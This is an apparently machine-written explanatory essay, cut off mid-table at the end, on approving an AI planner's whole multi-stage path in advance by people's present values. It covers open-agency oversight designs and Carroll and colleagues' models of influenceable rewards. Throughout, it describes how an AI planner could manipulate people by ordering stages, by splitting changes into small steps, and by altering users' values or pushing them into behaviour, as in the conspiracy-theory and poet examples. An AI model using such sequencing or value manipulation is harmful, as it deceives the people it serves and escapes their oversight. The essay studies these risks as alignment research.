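# Approving a whole path of change in advance, by present values

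## What it means to approve a whole path in advance

Up-front approval is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that can plan much further ahead than the people they serve. Before such a system changes anything, people as they are now, or something judging on their behalf, review the entire series of changes it proposes, including the final state, and accept or reject the series as a whole. The safeguard matters most when the changes would alter people's values, because someone halfway through such a plan no longer judges the rest of it as they would have at the start.

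In an imaginary case, an AI system offers a city thirty years of cognitive enhancement. In year one, any adult who wants it gets a drug that doubles working memory. In year ten, the system introduces an implant that lets people follow each other's reasoning directly. In year twenty, it introduces a treatment that weakens grief and jealousy, and with them the partiality that makes parents prefer their own child to a stranger's. By then, most residents have come to see that partiality as a kind of error. By year thirty, they spend most of the day in shared thought, raise children communally, seldom cook or visit graves, and say they are very content.

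The residents could decide on the whole programme before year one, or on each treatment as it comes up. These two procedures can easily give opposite answers. The residents might reject the programme at the start, but approve all three treatments if they decided on them one at a time.

The *planner* is the system that proposes the programme, usually an AI more capable than the residents. Each treatment is a *stage*, after which people's circumstances and values may differ. The *path* is the whole ordered series of stages and everything that happens along the way, such as what becomes of the people who decline the implant. The *endpoint* is the state of the world and of people's values after the last stage. The *initial values* are the ones people hold before the first stage.

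A path with three stages involves four sets of values: V0 at the start, V1 after the first stage, V2 after the second, and V3 at the end. *Up-front approval* applies V0 once to the whole path, before anything happens. *Stepwise approval* applies V0 to the drug, V1 to the implant and V2 to the last treatment. The two procedures differ because stepwise approval never applies V0 to the last treatment.

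None of this makes a change of values bad in itself. Schooling changes people's values, and so does having children. The programme differs because a planner foresees the change in some detail and could have picked a different one.

### Four judges of the same path

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagined seven successive versions of himself. The first wants to be more altruistic. Later versions come to care about all sentient creatures and then all living things, until the seventh values objects in general and dislikes seeing any of them destroyed. Most of the steps have some reason behind them, but the first Armstrong would be appalled by the seventh. The post was a challenge to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal that, roughly, an AI should act on what people would want if they were much smarter and more the people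 they wished to be. Commenters largely argued about which version of Armstrong gets to judge.

One possible judge is the person before any change, who has the initial values and no experience of what follows. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* described almost exactly this judge. In the commenter's proposal, the AI treats changing someone's values as an ordinary action and works out what later changes would follow. It does not make the first change if the person as they are now would find the later ones unpalatable. The commenter thought this "safe in some sense, but not ideal", because a profound racist would never accept the non-racist values he would hold with better evidence and fewer biases.

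People at each stage are better informed because they have lived through the earlier ones. Another commenter held that the first Armstrong deserves no vote on the last one's conclusions until he has gone through all the arguments, because he may not know what his own values already imply. That point is fair for arguments but weaker for drugs and implants, which can change a person's values without giving any reasons. It is weaker still if the planner has ordered the stages so that each makes people willing to accept the next (sequencing manipulation).

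Then there are the people at the end, looking back. They know best what the endpoint is like to live in. Unfortunately their approval also carries the least information, because the path has produced the values behind it: a programme whose last stage made people content with anything whatever would pass. Their refusal, if they did refuse, would come too late to prevent any of it. Still, it would be odd to ignore them altogether. One of Armstrong's readers imagined children who foresee that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play, and who set about finding a safe solution to the "problem of growing up". Few adults would wish that the children had succeeded. (A reply in the same thread doubted that the adults have better values at all; on its account adults worry about jobs and chequebooks mostly to keep the life they enjoyed as children.)

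The last candidate is an idealised judge, such as the better-informed self of Yudkowsky's proposal. This judge is meant to avoid both the ignorance of the first judge and the altered values of the later ones. But someone has to specify the idealisation, and learning more can change a person's values in different ways. As one of the commenters observed, a hundred heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make the same person care less. So the idealised judge is also the product of a path, made of lessons and upgrades in some order, and somebody would have to approve that path. The same problem appears in a joke from the thread, in which an AI asks its user to name the first forbidden step in Armstrong's series. The user doesn't feel clever enough to answer and asks for a little more intelligence, and the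 AI agrees, then asks him which methods of upgrading him are safe.

In up-front approval, the person as they are before the change starts makes the decision. The *initial judge* is whoever or whatever applies the initial values. This can be the residents themselves in year zero or a *stand-in*, which is a model, copy or representative meant to judge as they would.

### Designs in which someone can read the plan first

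A judge can approve a path in advance only if the path exists in some readable form before anyone acts on it, and in many AI systems it doesn't. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users may find it difficult or impossible to specify every element of a task beforehand, especially under uncertainty, and that AI agents are attractive because users can give them an end goal instead. The agent then works out the steps, and its users may learn the path only by watching the agent carry it out.

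The best-known alternative is the open agency model of Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler contrasts it with the picture that long dominated discussions of AI control, in which one powerful agent both plans and acts, and its plans may be uninterpretable and in effect secret. His design separates the roles:

- Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and write a variety of plans, most of which nobody will use.
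- Independent critics and evaluators compare the plans and help to select one.
- Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within schedules and budgets.
- Monitors, again independent, watch the results and guide revisions of the plan.

The split is by role and relationship, not competence, so a very capable model could fill any of the roles. Human institutions already work this way on large projects. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the example of spacecraft that reach the Moon although no one person fully understands them. In the essay's version, the planning models compete to produce better options and sharper criticisms, and humans choose with advice from AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs.

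The evaluator in this design therefore receives several written plans for the same goal, with their budgets, projected outcomes, and the critics' objections to each. It can select a plan, reject plans, or demand revisions. The systems that will execute the plans must be able to understand them, and Drexler expects that humans may be able to read them too, though "with caveats". A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection for that reason alone. A human need not do all the reading. In the discussion under the post, one participant took the evaluator to be a model that checks plans and projected outcomes against the users' preferences, which would make it a stand-in in the sense above.

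One reader worried that an organisation with so many human parts would be too slow to stop a hostile AI, and was told that automated evaluators could run in real time. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* raised an objection that is more troublesome here: a system made entirely of well-behaved components can still drift somewhere nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. Separating the planner from the evaluator gives someone the chance to examine where a plan leads, but it does not ensure that anyone is assigned to look that far ahead.

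### Judging the endpoint and judging the way there

An evaluator that looks thirty years ahead could judge only whether year thirty is acceptable, or it could also judge the years leading up to it.

The enhancement programme could reach the same endpoint in two ways. In one version, people who decline the implant keep their jobs and schools and live out their lives among neighbours who still make time for them. In the other, the planner puts the first drug in the water supply, the unenhanced lose their work around year twelve, and several thousand people die of complications from the implant. By year thirty the two cities are indistinguishable, and their inhabitants are equally content. An evaluator who looks only at the endpoint must rate both versions equally.

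Such an evaluator misses the losses along the way and who bears them. People looking back are particularly poor judges of who bore the losses, because those who died are not among them. The evaluator also misses consent, since the condition of the city in year thirty may not show whether anyone asked the residents before dosing them in year one.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes a design that takes this seriously. The design relies on a formal model that predicts how the world would develop under a given policy, and its safety test applies to whole trajectories through that model. Davidad hypothesizes that trajectories have features, understandable to humans, such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety highly probable. During an initial period, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, the test would count only the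 difference that the AI's own actions make to those features, so harms that would have happened anyway would not count against it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a longer explanation of the design, traces its name and many of its ideas to Drexler. Davidad now considers the early draft largely outdated by a later research programme, Safeguarded AI.

The same design includes AI services that help people state what they want. Some of these services search for trajectories that satisfy every wish people have stated so far but that people would still strongly disapprove of. If the residents had so far described only the city they hoped to live in, such a search should find trajectories like the water-supply version of the programme.

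### Approving a path and choosing the best one

An evaluator approves a path if it is better than no change. This is a yes-or-no judgement, and it differs from maximisation, which means finding the best of all the available paths.

Suppose the residents of year zero, judging by V0, would give 50 points to a future without the programme and 52, 70 and 90 points to three versions of it. All three versions pass the approval test. If the planner proposes only the version worth 52, the residents will correctly approve it and never hear of the one worth 90. Approval ensures that the outcome is no worse by V0 than having no programme, but it leaves the planner considerable freedom to choose among the versions that pass.

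Maximisation removes that freedom, at least in theory, but it requires much more of the residents' judgment. They can approve a path by judging only whether it meets one threshold, but to pick the best they have to rank every path on offer. That ranking must be reliable near the top, where the paths are likely to be the least familiar and a small error can change which one they get.

Davidad's architecture separates choosing a policy from approving it. A "bargaining solver" makes the choice by calculating how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selecting one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Approval, in the sense used here, happens in a later review. The stakeholders receive reports on the selected policy and on the course the world would take without it, then decide by a weighted majority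 vote (or by some procedure that a weighted majority prefers) whether the policy is ready to deploy.

The second of those reports needs care because "no change" is misleading. If a city turns down the programme, its values will still drift over the thirty years under the influence of schools, advertisers and other AI systems, and the residents of year zero might not like the result. The fair comparison is between the programme and that drift. A planner that describes the alternative as the present day, preserved, is comparing its path with something nobody can have. This need not favour the planner, because people fond of the present would turn down programmes that improve on their actual prospects.

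### Plans that change the evaluators

Drexler's examples for his model are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. People involved in such projects care about much the same things at the end as at the beginning, so V0 and V3 are nearly identical. It hardly matters which one the evaluator applies, and the monitors can use the original standard to tell whether the plan has gone wrong.

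The enhancement programme changes the people who monitor it. Whoever checks progress in year fifteen has had the drug and the implant and judges by V2. If the implant has damaged something that people valued in year zero, the monitors may not see this as damage, and so may not report it. Revision has the same problem. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes using feedback to revise "both means and ends", which is sensible for a factory. But in year twenty of the programme, people would be revising the ends according to ends that the first two stages had helped to give them.

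The written plan also becomes harder to interpret. A projected outcome such as "95 per cent of residents will be glad they took part" is a forecast about V3. A capable planner could make it come true for many different endpoints, including some that would horrify the present residents, so it is weaker evidence for the plan than it sounds. An initial judge has to ask what the future residents will be glad about, and then assess that by V0.

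With up-front approval, people decide on the whole path before the first stage can influence them, so a planner cannot lead them by agreeable steps to an outcome they would have refused at the outset. But they must judge lives and values that they may not yet be able to understand.

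## How a judge fixed in advance removes the planner's control over order

Armstrong imagined a series of seven selves that ends in disaster without any planner. The first wants to be more altruistic, so the second makes himself a perfectly altruistic utilitarian towards humans and begins to care more about animals. The third cannot see why humans should count for more than animals. The fourth cannot say exactly what sentience is, so by then all living things count. The fifth has the same trouble defining life, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value anything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth cannot say what makes a thing worthwhile and values everything. The seventh is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to try to destroy all life and create a static world for the remaining objects.

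Armstrong claimed only that this kind of drift is possible, not that it is inevitable, and that he would therefore want "my initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict". He did not think the seventh Armstrong's values deserved respect just because the first would have reached them by a route he wanted to follow. Under torture, he wrote, he could probably be made to accept any values, so the mere fact that a set of values grew out of his own counts for little. And once he knows where the route leads, he has a reason to change it, even if he is not sure whether to give up altruism, self-modification or learning.

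Readers of the post disagreed about which step to forbid. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps had reasons. A third noticed that valuing "all worthwhile things" is circular and expected a cleverer Armstrong to spot this. An initial judge who can see the full series doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because he can refuse the series for where it ends without knowing which step was the mistake.

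Some chains of this kind end well. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from 2022, Armstrong traced "a relatively straight line" from the sentence "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although that result seems to contradict what its writers intended. A judge fixed when the sentence was written might well have refused that path too. Each extension can look reasonable to the people making it, whether the chain leads to votes for women or to a world of rocks.

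### Ten small gains that add up to a large loss

Suppose each stage of a programme gives people a benefit of 2 and moves their values by 1 unit. Whoever judges the programme counts the benefit, then subtracts the square of the distance between their own values and the values that would result.

With stepwise approval, each judge measures change from the values they hold at the time. The next stage would move values 1 unit away from theirs, so the loss is 1² = 1 and the stage nets 2 − 1 = +1. All ten judges get this same result, so every stage passes and the verdicts add up to +10.

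The initial values give a very different total. After n stages people have received 2n in benefits, but their values are n units from where they began, so the programme scores

2n − n².

By the initial values, the total is +1 for one stage, 0 for two, −3 for three and −80 for ten. Stage k adds 2 in benefits and raises the loss from (k − 1)² to k², so it is worth 3 − 2k. The first stage is worth +1, the second −1 and the tenth −17. The people who approve the tenth stage score it at +1. The gap arises because the loss grows faster as the distance increases.

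A planner could exploit this by cutting a large change into pieces. If it offered all ten units at once, with the full benefit of 20, people would score the offer at 20 − 100 and refuse. In five equal stages, each would bring a benefit of 4 and a loss of 2² = 4, so people would be indifferent. In six or more equal stages, each would have a positive score, so people would accept. The total change is the same in every case, and equally bad by the initial values.

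The example depends on squaring the distance. If the loss equaled the distance, ten stages would score 20 − 10 = +10 by the initial values, and the two procedures would agree. So this sort of drift threatens people whose dislike of a change in their values grows much faster than the size of the change. Most people are probably like that, and the first Armstrong certainly is.

### The same two changes in a different order

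The ten stages above are identical, so their order cannot matter. It starts to matter when one change affects how people judge another.

Let A be the implant from the imaginary city and B the treatment that weakens grief and jealousy. By the initial values, A scores +3, B scores −5 and the two together score −2. But living with A changes how people regard partiality, and those who already have it give adding B a score of +2.

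| | A offered first | B offered first, once |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise approval | People accept A (+3), then accept B (+2). They end with both. | People refuse B (−5), then accept A (+3). They end with A only. |
| Up-front approval of the package | People refuse (−2). | People refuse (−2). |

With stepwise approval, the planner's choice of order decides whether the city ends at −2 or at +3 by the values it started with. A planner that wants B for reasons of its own can get it by offering A first. It need not lie about either change, and the residents will sincerely agree to both. This is the simplest form of sequencing manipulation. The table assumes that each change is offered only once. If the planner may repeat an offer, it can start with B, be refused, offer A, and then offer B again to people who now want it.

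The residents might protect themselves simply by looking ahead. If they know that accepting A will lead them to accept B, they should treat an offer of A as an offer of both and turn it down. This works, but they lose the +3 they could have had from A alone, because they cannot rely on their later selves to stop there. Similarly, in the drift example, someone who foresees all ten stages will refuse the first, although that stage alone would have been worth having. Up-front approval lets people accept "A, and then nothing further", provided that the second half of the agreement holds. Looking ahead also requires the residents to guess what the planner will offer next and how they will feel about it by then, whereas up-front approval requires the planner to include the later stages in the proposal.

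### Why order stops working on the judge

In stepwise approval, people judge the third stage by V2, which results from the first two stages. The planner therefore chooses both what people will judge and, through the earlier stages, the standard they will use.

In up-front approval the planner submits a path p, which passes only if

V0(p) > V0(no programme).

The planner still chooses p, but it has no influence over V0. Putting the same stages in a different order produces a different path, which the initial judge may rate higher or lower. For example, residents could reasonably think it safer to get the implant after a decade of research than before. Order can therefore still affect the judge's assessment of a path, but the planner can no longer use it to change the judge.

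This argument needs four conditions:

1. **The judge's values are settled before the planner can affect them.** If the planner spends the year before the vote persuading residents that partiality is an error, B may already score +2 on the day. That year was a first stage which nobody approved.
2. **The plan specifies every stage.** A plan that reads "the implant, and then whatever the residents want" might look like +3 to the judge, but it ends with both changes.
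3. **The planner carries out exactly the plan that the judge approved.** If the residents approve A alone and the planner then comes back with B, the people who answer will have the implant.
4. **The judge understands the plan.** Suppose the description leaves the judge thinking that B is worth −1. The package then appears to score +2 and passes, although its real score by the judge's own values is still −2.

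One of Armstrong's readers suggested counting the possible endpoints of such a process to see how much the initial values matter. If many starting points lead to only a few endpoints, the process determines the result more than the starting values do. Someone replied that a process with ten trillion starting points and a thousand endpoints would be clearly flawed. Another reader saw nothing wrong with it, since there may be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. That seems right for a process nobody controls. But if a planner chooses the order, the few endpoints may be the ones that suit the planner, and we couldn't tell this from their number alone.

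### Pain in steps too small to feel

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which each step is acceptable but the whole series is not. A man wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and he gets $10,000 each time he advances it by one. As White (2017) describes the puzzle, the man cannot feel the difference between any two adjacent settings, so he always prefers to advance and take the money. By setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to have the device turned off.

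If someone had asked the self-torturer at setting 0 to approve the complete path to 1,000, he would have refused. This resembles the drift example, except that his values never change. At setting 1,000 he wants money and dislikes pain just as he did at 0, and he knows that he has made a bad bargain. The residents of the city in year thirty feel no such regret that could alert them to a problem.

Quinn himself answered that a reasonable plan, made at the start with a correct forecast of everything to come, including later preferences, still binds the man when he is tempted to go on. This is close to up-front approval, and it relies on the third condition above. But although the man at setting 0 can say that going to 1,000 is worse than not starting, he cannot say which setting is best, because he prefers each setting to the one before it. A judge with preferences like his could still compare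 a single path with no change and approve or reject it, but could not pick the best of several paths.

Some philosophers reply that adjacent settings cannot all feel the same, or else setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0. On this view, some of the steps make the man slightly worse off without his noticing, and he mistakenly treats a harm he cannot detect as no harm, up to a thousand times. The judges in the drift example each count the loss of 1 correctly. By the initial values, they go wrong only because each measures the loss from a new starting point.

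### Agendas that decide a vote

When several people decide by majority, the order of proposals can determine the result even if each person's preferences are consistent and never change. For example, a club with three members might be choosing among three fleets of aircraft, X, Y and Z. Ann ranks them X, Y, Z. Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks them Z, X, Y. Two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, the club gets Z. Starting with Y against Z gives it X, and starting with Z against X gives it Y. The chair can therefore get any of the three fleets by choosing which pair the club votes on first.

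McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are not unusual. In his model, voters choose among policies that vary in at least two respects, such as the level of tax and the size of the army, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Unless those ideals balance in a very exact way, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached a similar result on weaker assumptions, requiring only that people's preferences be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. A series of votes can then reach virtually any policy, including ones that are not Pareto optimal.

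A series of majority votes could therefore take a group from its present policy to one that every member likes less. If the members chose between those two policies at the start, they would unanimously reject the second. Having them choose at the start is the up-front remedy, applied to a case where nobody's values change.

In practice, the person who sets the agenda probably has less power than the theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is much easier to move votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The simple account of the agenda-setter's power also assumes that people vote at each step without considering what the result will lead to.

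The best-known practical attempt took place in a large flying club, where two members, Plott and Levine, used their theory on the others. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), the club was about to choose the size and composition of its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda. A meeting cannot compare several hundred fleets in pairs, so somebody has to decide whether it first settles, say, the number of aircraft or the type, and each vote then eliminates a group of fleets.

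*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), the working paper behind the article, contains a mathematical model of how these groupings affect a group's choice. Levine and Plott applied the model to a real decision, ran several series of experiments, and offered the results as evidence that the agenda is a major influence on what a group chooses and that its effect is regular enough to model. They concluded that within some range of circumstances a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone, but they did not yet know how wide that range is.

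An agenda-setter of this kind can succeed only if the members disagree. If they all wanted the same fleet, no sequence of votes between pairs of fleets would get them to choose another. A planner that changes values can lead even a single person, or a city in complete agreement, because it changes what people want instead of exploiting how a group combines their wants.

The voting results also apply to a fixed judge if that judge is a group. Suppose the residents of year zero are the initial judge and compare five rival programmes in a series of majority votes. Whoever schedules the votes may be able to determine which programme wins, even before the first stage has changed anyone. To prevent this, the residents have to vote once on each complete path against having no programme, or use another rule whose result does not depend on the order of the votes.

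### Standards that shift with earlier cases

People's standards can also change without any drug, implant or argument. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) first tested this with dots on a screen. Twenty-one students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. Students whose mix stayed the same hardly changed their judgments.

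The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and offered them money for it. In later studies, the team found the same pattern in judgements of whether faces were threatening and whether research was ethical. In the ethics study, participants acted as a review board and read 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have let through before.

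Suppose a city relied on stepwise approval and told later residents to keep applying the values of year zero. Experiments by Levari and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this instruction would be enough. People in the experiments failed to keep a standard steady even for something as simple as the colour blue, although they were trying to and were being paid to.

The experiments may not show value change, since participants who rejected more of the ambiguous proposals could have cared about ethics exactly as much as before and changed only what they counted as unethical. They also became stricter, so these results do not show people slowly getting used to worse and worse proposals. If anything, a planner that wanted a lenient judge would need to make bad proposals more common. Levari and colleagues did find that people's concept of blue shrank when blue dots became more frequent,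 but they tested an increase only with dots. The effect also does not require gradual change, since a sudden drop in the number of blue dots produced it too.

Later work suggests the effect is less uniform. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a shift in the same direction in judgements about symptoms, but the effect sizes were small. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the shift reversed once participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They then became too reluctant to report the rare category. In some practical tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the category did not reliably expand even when people got no feedback.

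Feedback of that sort requires a correct answer, which the experimenter has for dots and road hazards. But residents in year fifteen judging whether weaker grief is a loss could at most look up what the residents of year zero said, and that record exists only if someone asked them before the programme began.

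## Scoring a path by the values people start with

The test V0(p) > V0(no programme) assumes that the initial judge can score a whole path. But a path consists of many moments, and by the time most of them arrive, the people living through them no longer hold V0. Somebody has to decide whose values to use to score each moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where the person an AI serves can change and the AI can cause the change.

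### A decision model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's choices over time as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the AI can take, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, scores every step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing an action in any situation, with the highest expected total reward.

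The dynamic-reward version adds a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers whatever in a person affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition function now gives the next θ together with the next state of the world, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

As a result, one event can have several scores. Let R(θ; t) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. Over n steps the person passes through θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to θₙ, and there are at least three natural ways to add up the scores:

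- **Initial reward:** R(θ₀; 0) + R(θ₀; 1) + … + R(θ₀; n−1). The person as they are at the start scores every step, including steps that happen long after they have changed.
- **Real-time reward:** R(θ₀; 0) + R(θ₁; 1) + … + R(θₙ₋₁; n−1). Whoever the person is at a given step scores that step.
- **Final reward:** R(θₙ; 0) + R(θₙ; 1) + … + R(θₙ; n−1). The person at the end looks back and scores everything.

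The first, the initial-reward objective, is the closest of the three to up-front approval, but it calls for the best path, not just an acceptable one.

Carroll and colleagues argue that AI developers already use rough versions of all three. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period uses real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A developer uses initial reward when they learn a model of somebody's preferences once, then train a system to maximise it over long interactions.

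Treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it does not remove the choice of which θ scores which step. The most obvious rule is to score each step by the current θ, which is the same as real-time reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores each showing at −100, even a showing to a future Bob who would enjoy it. Influenced Bob scores each showing at +100, even if he were to stop believing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume both score doing nothing at 0.

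If the AI never shows Bob a conspiracy theory, every total is 0. If it shows him one at each of five steps, the totals are:

| | Bob starts natural | Bob starts influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −500 | +500 |
| Real-time reward | −100 + 400 = +300 | +500 |
| Final reward | +500 | +500 |

So an AI maximising initial reward leaves natural Bob alone, while showing him the theories is best in every other case in the table.

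With real-time reward, natural Bob objects once, which loses 100 in reward, and after that nobody is left to object. Later rewards offset the loss by the third step. With final reward, the change produces a net gain even if there is only one step, because a single showing turns Bob into someone who approves of it in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. They consider finite settings without chance, in which the person has two possible selves and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, so over a long enough period the higher average outweighs it.

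This can happen even when both selves oppose it. In another of their examples, the original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the altered self gives 25 and 20. Each would tell the AI to do nothing. Yet ten steps of doing nothing score 50 by real-time reward, and ten steps of influence score 0 + 9 × 20 = 180. The AI gets a higher score by producing the altered self because he rates both options higher than the original self does.

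Someone committed to real-time reward could answer that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. They could add that if natural Bob minded enough to outweigh years of later enjoyment, he should have given a score of −10,000. But influenced Bob could then raise his own score, and natural Bob could raise his again. Comparing their scores only makes sense if 100 points from one self mean the same as 100 points from another, and it isn't clear what would make that true. Initial reward avoids this problem because it uses only natural Bob's scores, so multiplying all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand wouldn't change what natural Bob prefers.

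### The same rule from a bad start

The right-hand column of the table shows the drawback of this protection. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first asks him, θ₀ is his influenced self, and an AI maximising initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Suppose he has a small chance of recovering by accident at each step. If he recovers, he will want the AI to stop, but the AI will ignore this and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

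Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a small-scale version of what other writers call value lock-in when it happens to whole societies. The rule protects natural Bob and traps influenced Bob for the same reason, which is that later selves do not count in the total. Nothing in the rule distinguishes a good starting point from a bad one. Asking again later need not help either, because a Bob who has been kept in his influenced state will simply repeat his earlier answer. (Whether present people have any right to bind later ones in this way is a moral question that the model leaves open.)

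Lock-in can happen even when the starting values are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a human playing a cooperative cooking game starts out liking only one job, delivering finished dishes. Doing a job makes the player like it more. The player wanders over to the onions and notices that carrying one back would take almost no effort and would help the team's score. After doing it once, the player would enjoy both jobs equally and spend less time on deliveries. Under the player's initial values, carrying onions earns no credit beyond its effect on the team's score, so a robot maximising initial reward has an incentive to block the player, who then never discovers that onions are fun.

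Up-front approval is somewhat less prone to lock-in than maximising the total is. Influenced Bob would approve a plan to keep him as he is, since it scores 500 and doing nothing scores 0. But a planner that only needs approval doesn't have to propose that plan, and if it proposes nothing, Bob recovers by himself. An AI maximising the total has to keep him influenced. Approval by a badly placed judge still allows lock-in and blocks some cures.

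### Which moment counts as the start

Bob's two selves disagree about almost everything, but a person can also disagree with themselves merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. At the start, going home scores 0, buying a membership and going home scores −1, and buying one and then exercising scores 1. Once they have the membership, going home scores 0 and exercising scores −1. They no longer want to carry out their plan, although they have learned nothing new.

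People's ranking of paths can change along the way because of how they discount the future. A way of discounting is *temporally consistent* if delaying two series of rewards by the same amount never changes which one it ranks higher. Only exponential discounting, which shrinks rewards by the same proportion for every unit of delay, has this property. With any other kind, a path that looks best from the start may not look best from the middle.

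In the gym case, most people would probably side with the person at the start. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a similar case with a less happy result. An imaginary human wants a long-term reward, whose weight fades slowly with delay, and a short-term one, such as food or sex, whose weight fades fast. The weights reset every turn, so a nearby pleasure always counts for a lot. One obvious way to remove the inconsistency is to freeze the weights as they are now and apply them for good.

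Suppose the long-term reward keeps 99% of its weight with each turn of delay and the short-term one keeps 50%. At the start, a pleasure ten turns away has (0.50/0.99)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the weight of a long-term reward at the same turn. The person who reaches turn ten would have given it full weight. Freezing therefore nearly removes short-term pleasure from the rest of this person's life, which Armstrong counts as a serious drawback. Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment that freezing seems correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor will want the successor to have the agent's present goals. Her argument is right about what the agent will choose, but it doesn't establish whether the choice is good for the people who have to live with it. A resident of year zero who discounts like Armstrong's human could approve thirty years of self-improvement with very little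 short-term pleasure.

### A poet who hates poetry

An AI scored entirely by θ₀ can still have a reason to tamper with the person, even though no change to them can affect the scoring. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then find that he dislikes it. Ambitious Derek scores every step spent as a poet highly, so an AI maximising initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him for ever, even though Derek scores each of those steps at −10 once he is a poet.

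An initial-reward objective can lead an AI to make a person's later life arbitrarily bad by the standards that person then holds. Suppose ambitious Derek gives each step as a poet some positive score b, and the later Derek gives it −c. Over n steps, the total that the AI maximises is nb. Because c doesn't appear in that total, the AI would do the same thing whether c were 10 or 10 million.

In Derek's case, changing his values is a side effect of getting him to write. In a second example, which the paper calls implausible, the change is the means to the goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The original Charlie scores the result at 0, an improvement. The anxious Charlie, who drinks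 two units but wants three, scores it at −5.

A fixed judge thus removes the planner's gain from changing the judge, but leaves any gain from changing what people do. People act on the values they have at the time. If the state of the world that scores highest under θ₀ requires behaviour that people would only adopt with other values, then maximising initial reward means giving them those values. So the fixed judge of the last section cannot rule out plans that alter people. It only ensures that the alterations are judged by the original values.

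The model leaves out something that a judge who saw the whole path would see. R(θ₀; t) depends on the situation and on what the AI does, but not on the person's state of mind at step t. Ambitious Derek can score being a poet, but not *being a poet who hates it*. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes in θ directly. The ten-stage drift example needs this, since its judges subtract points for changes in their own values. An initial judge who reads in the plan that he will be miserable can at least take it into account. Derek might go ahead anyway, given what he says about happiness, and it's not obvious that this would be a mistake.

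### Eight choices of scorer

The paper compares eight objectives, including two of its own. The table gives the best policy under each for natural Bob and ambitious Derek, assuming the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
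| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Push, then stop at the last step |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the AI | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how values would have developed without it | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with all later steps ignored | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
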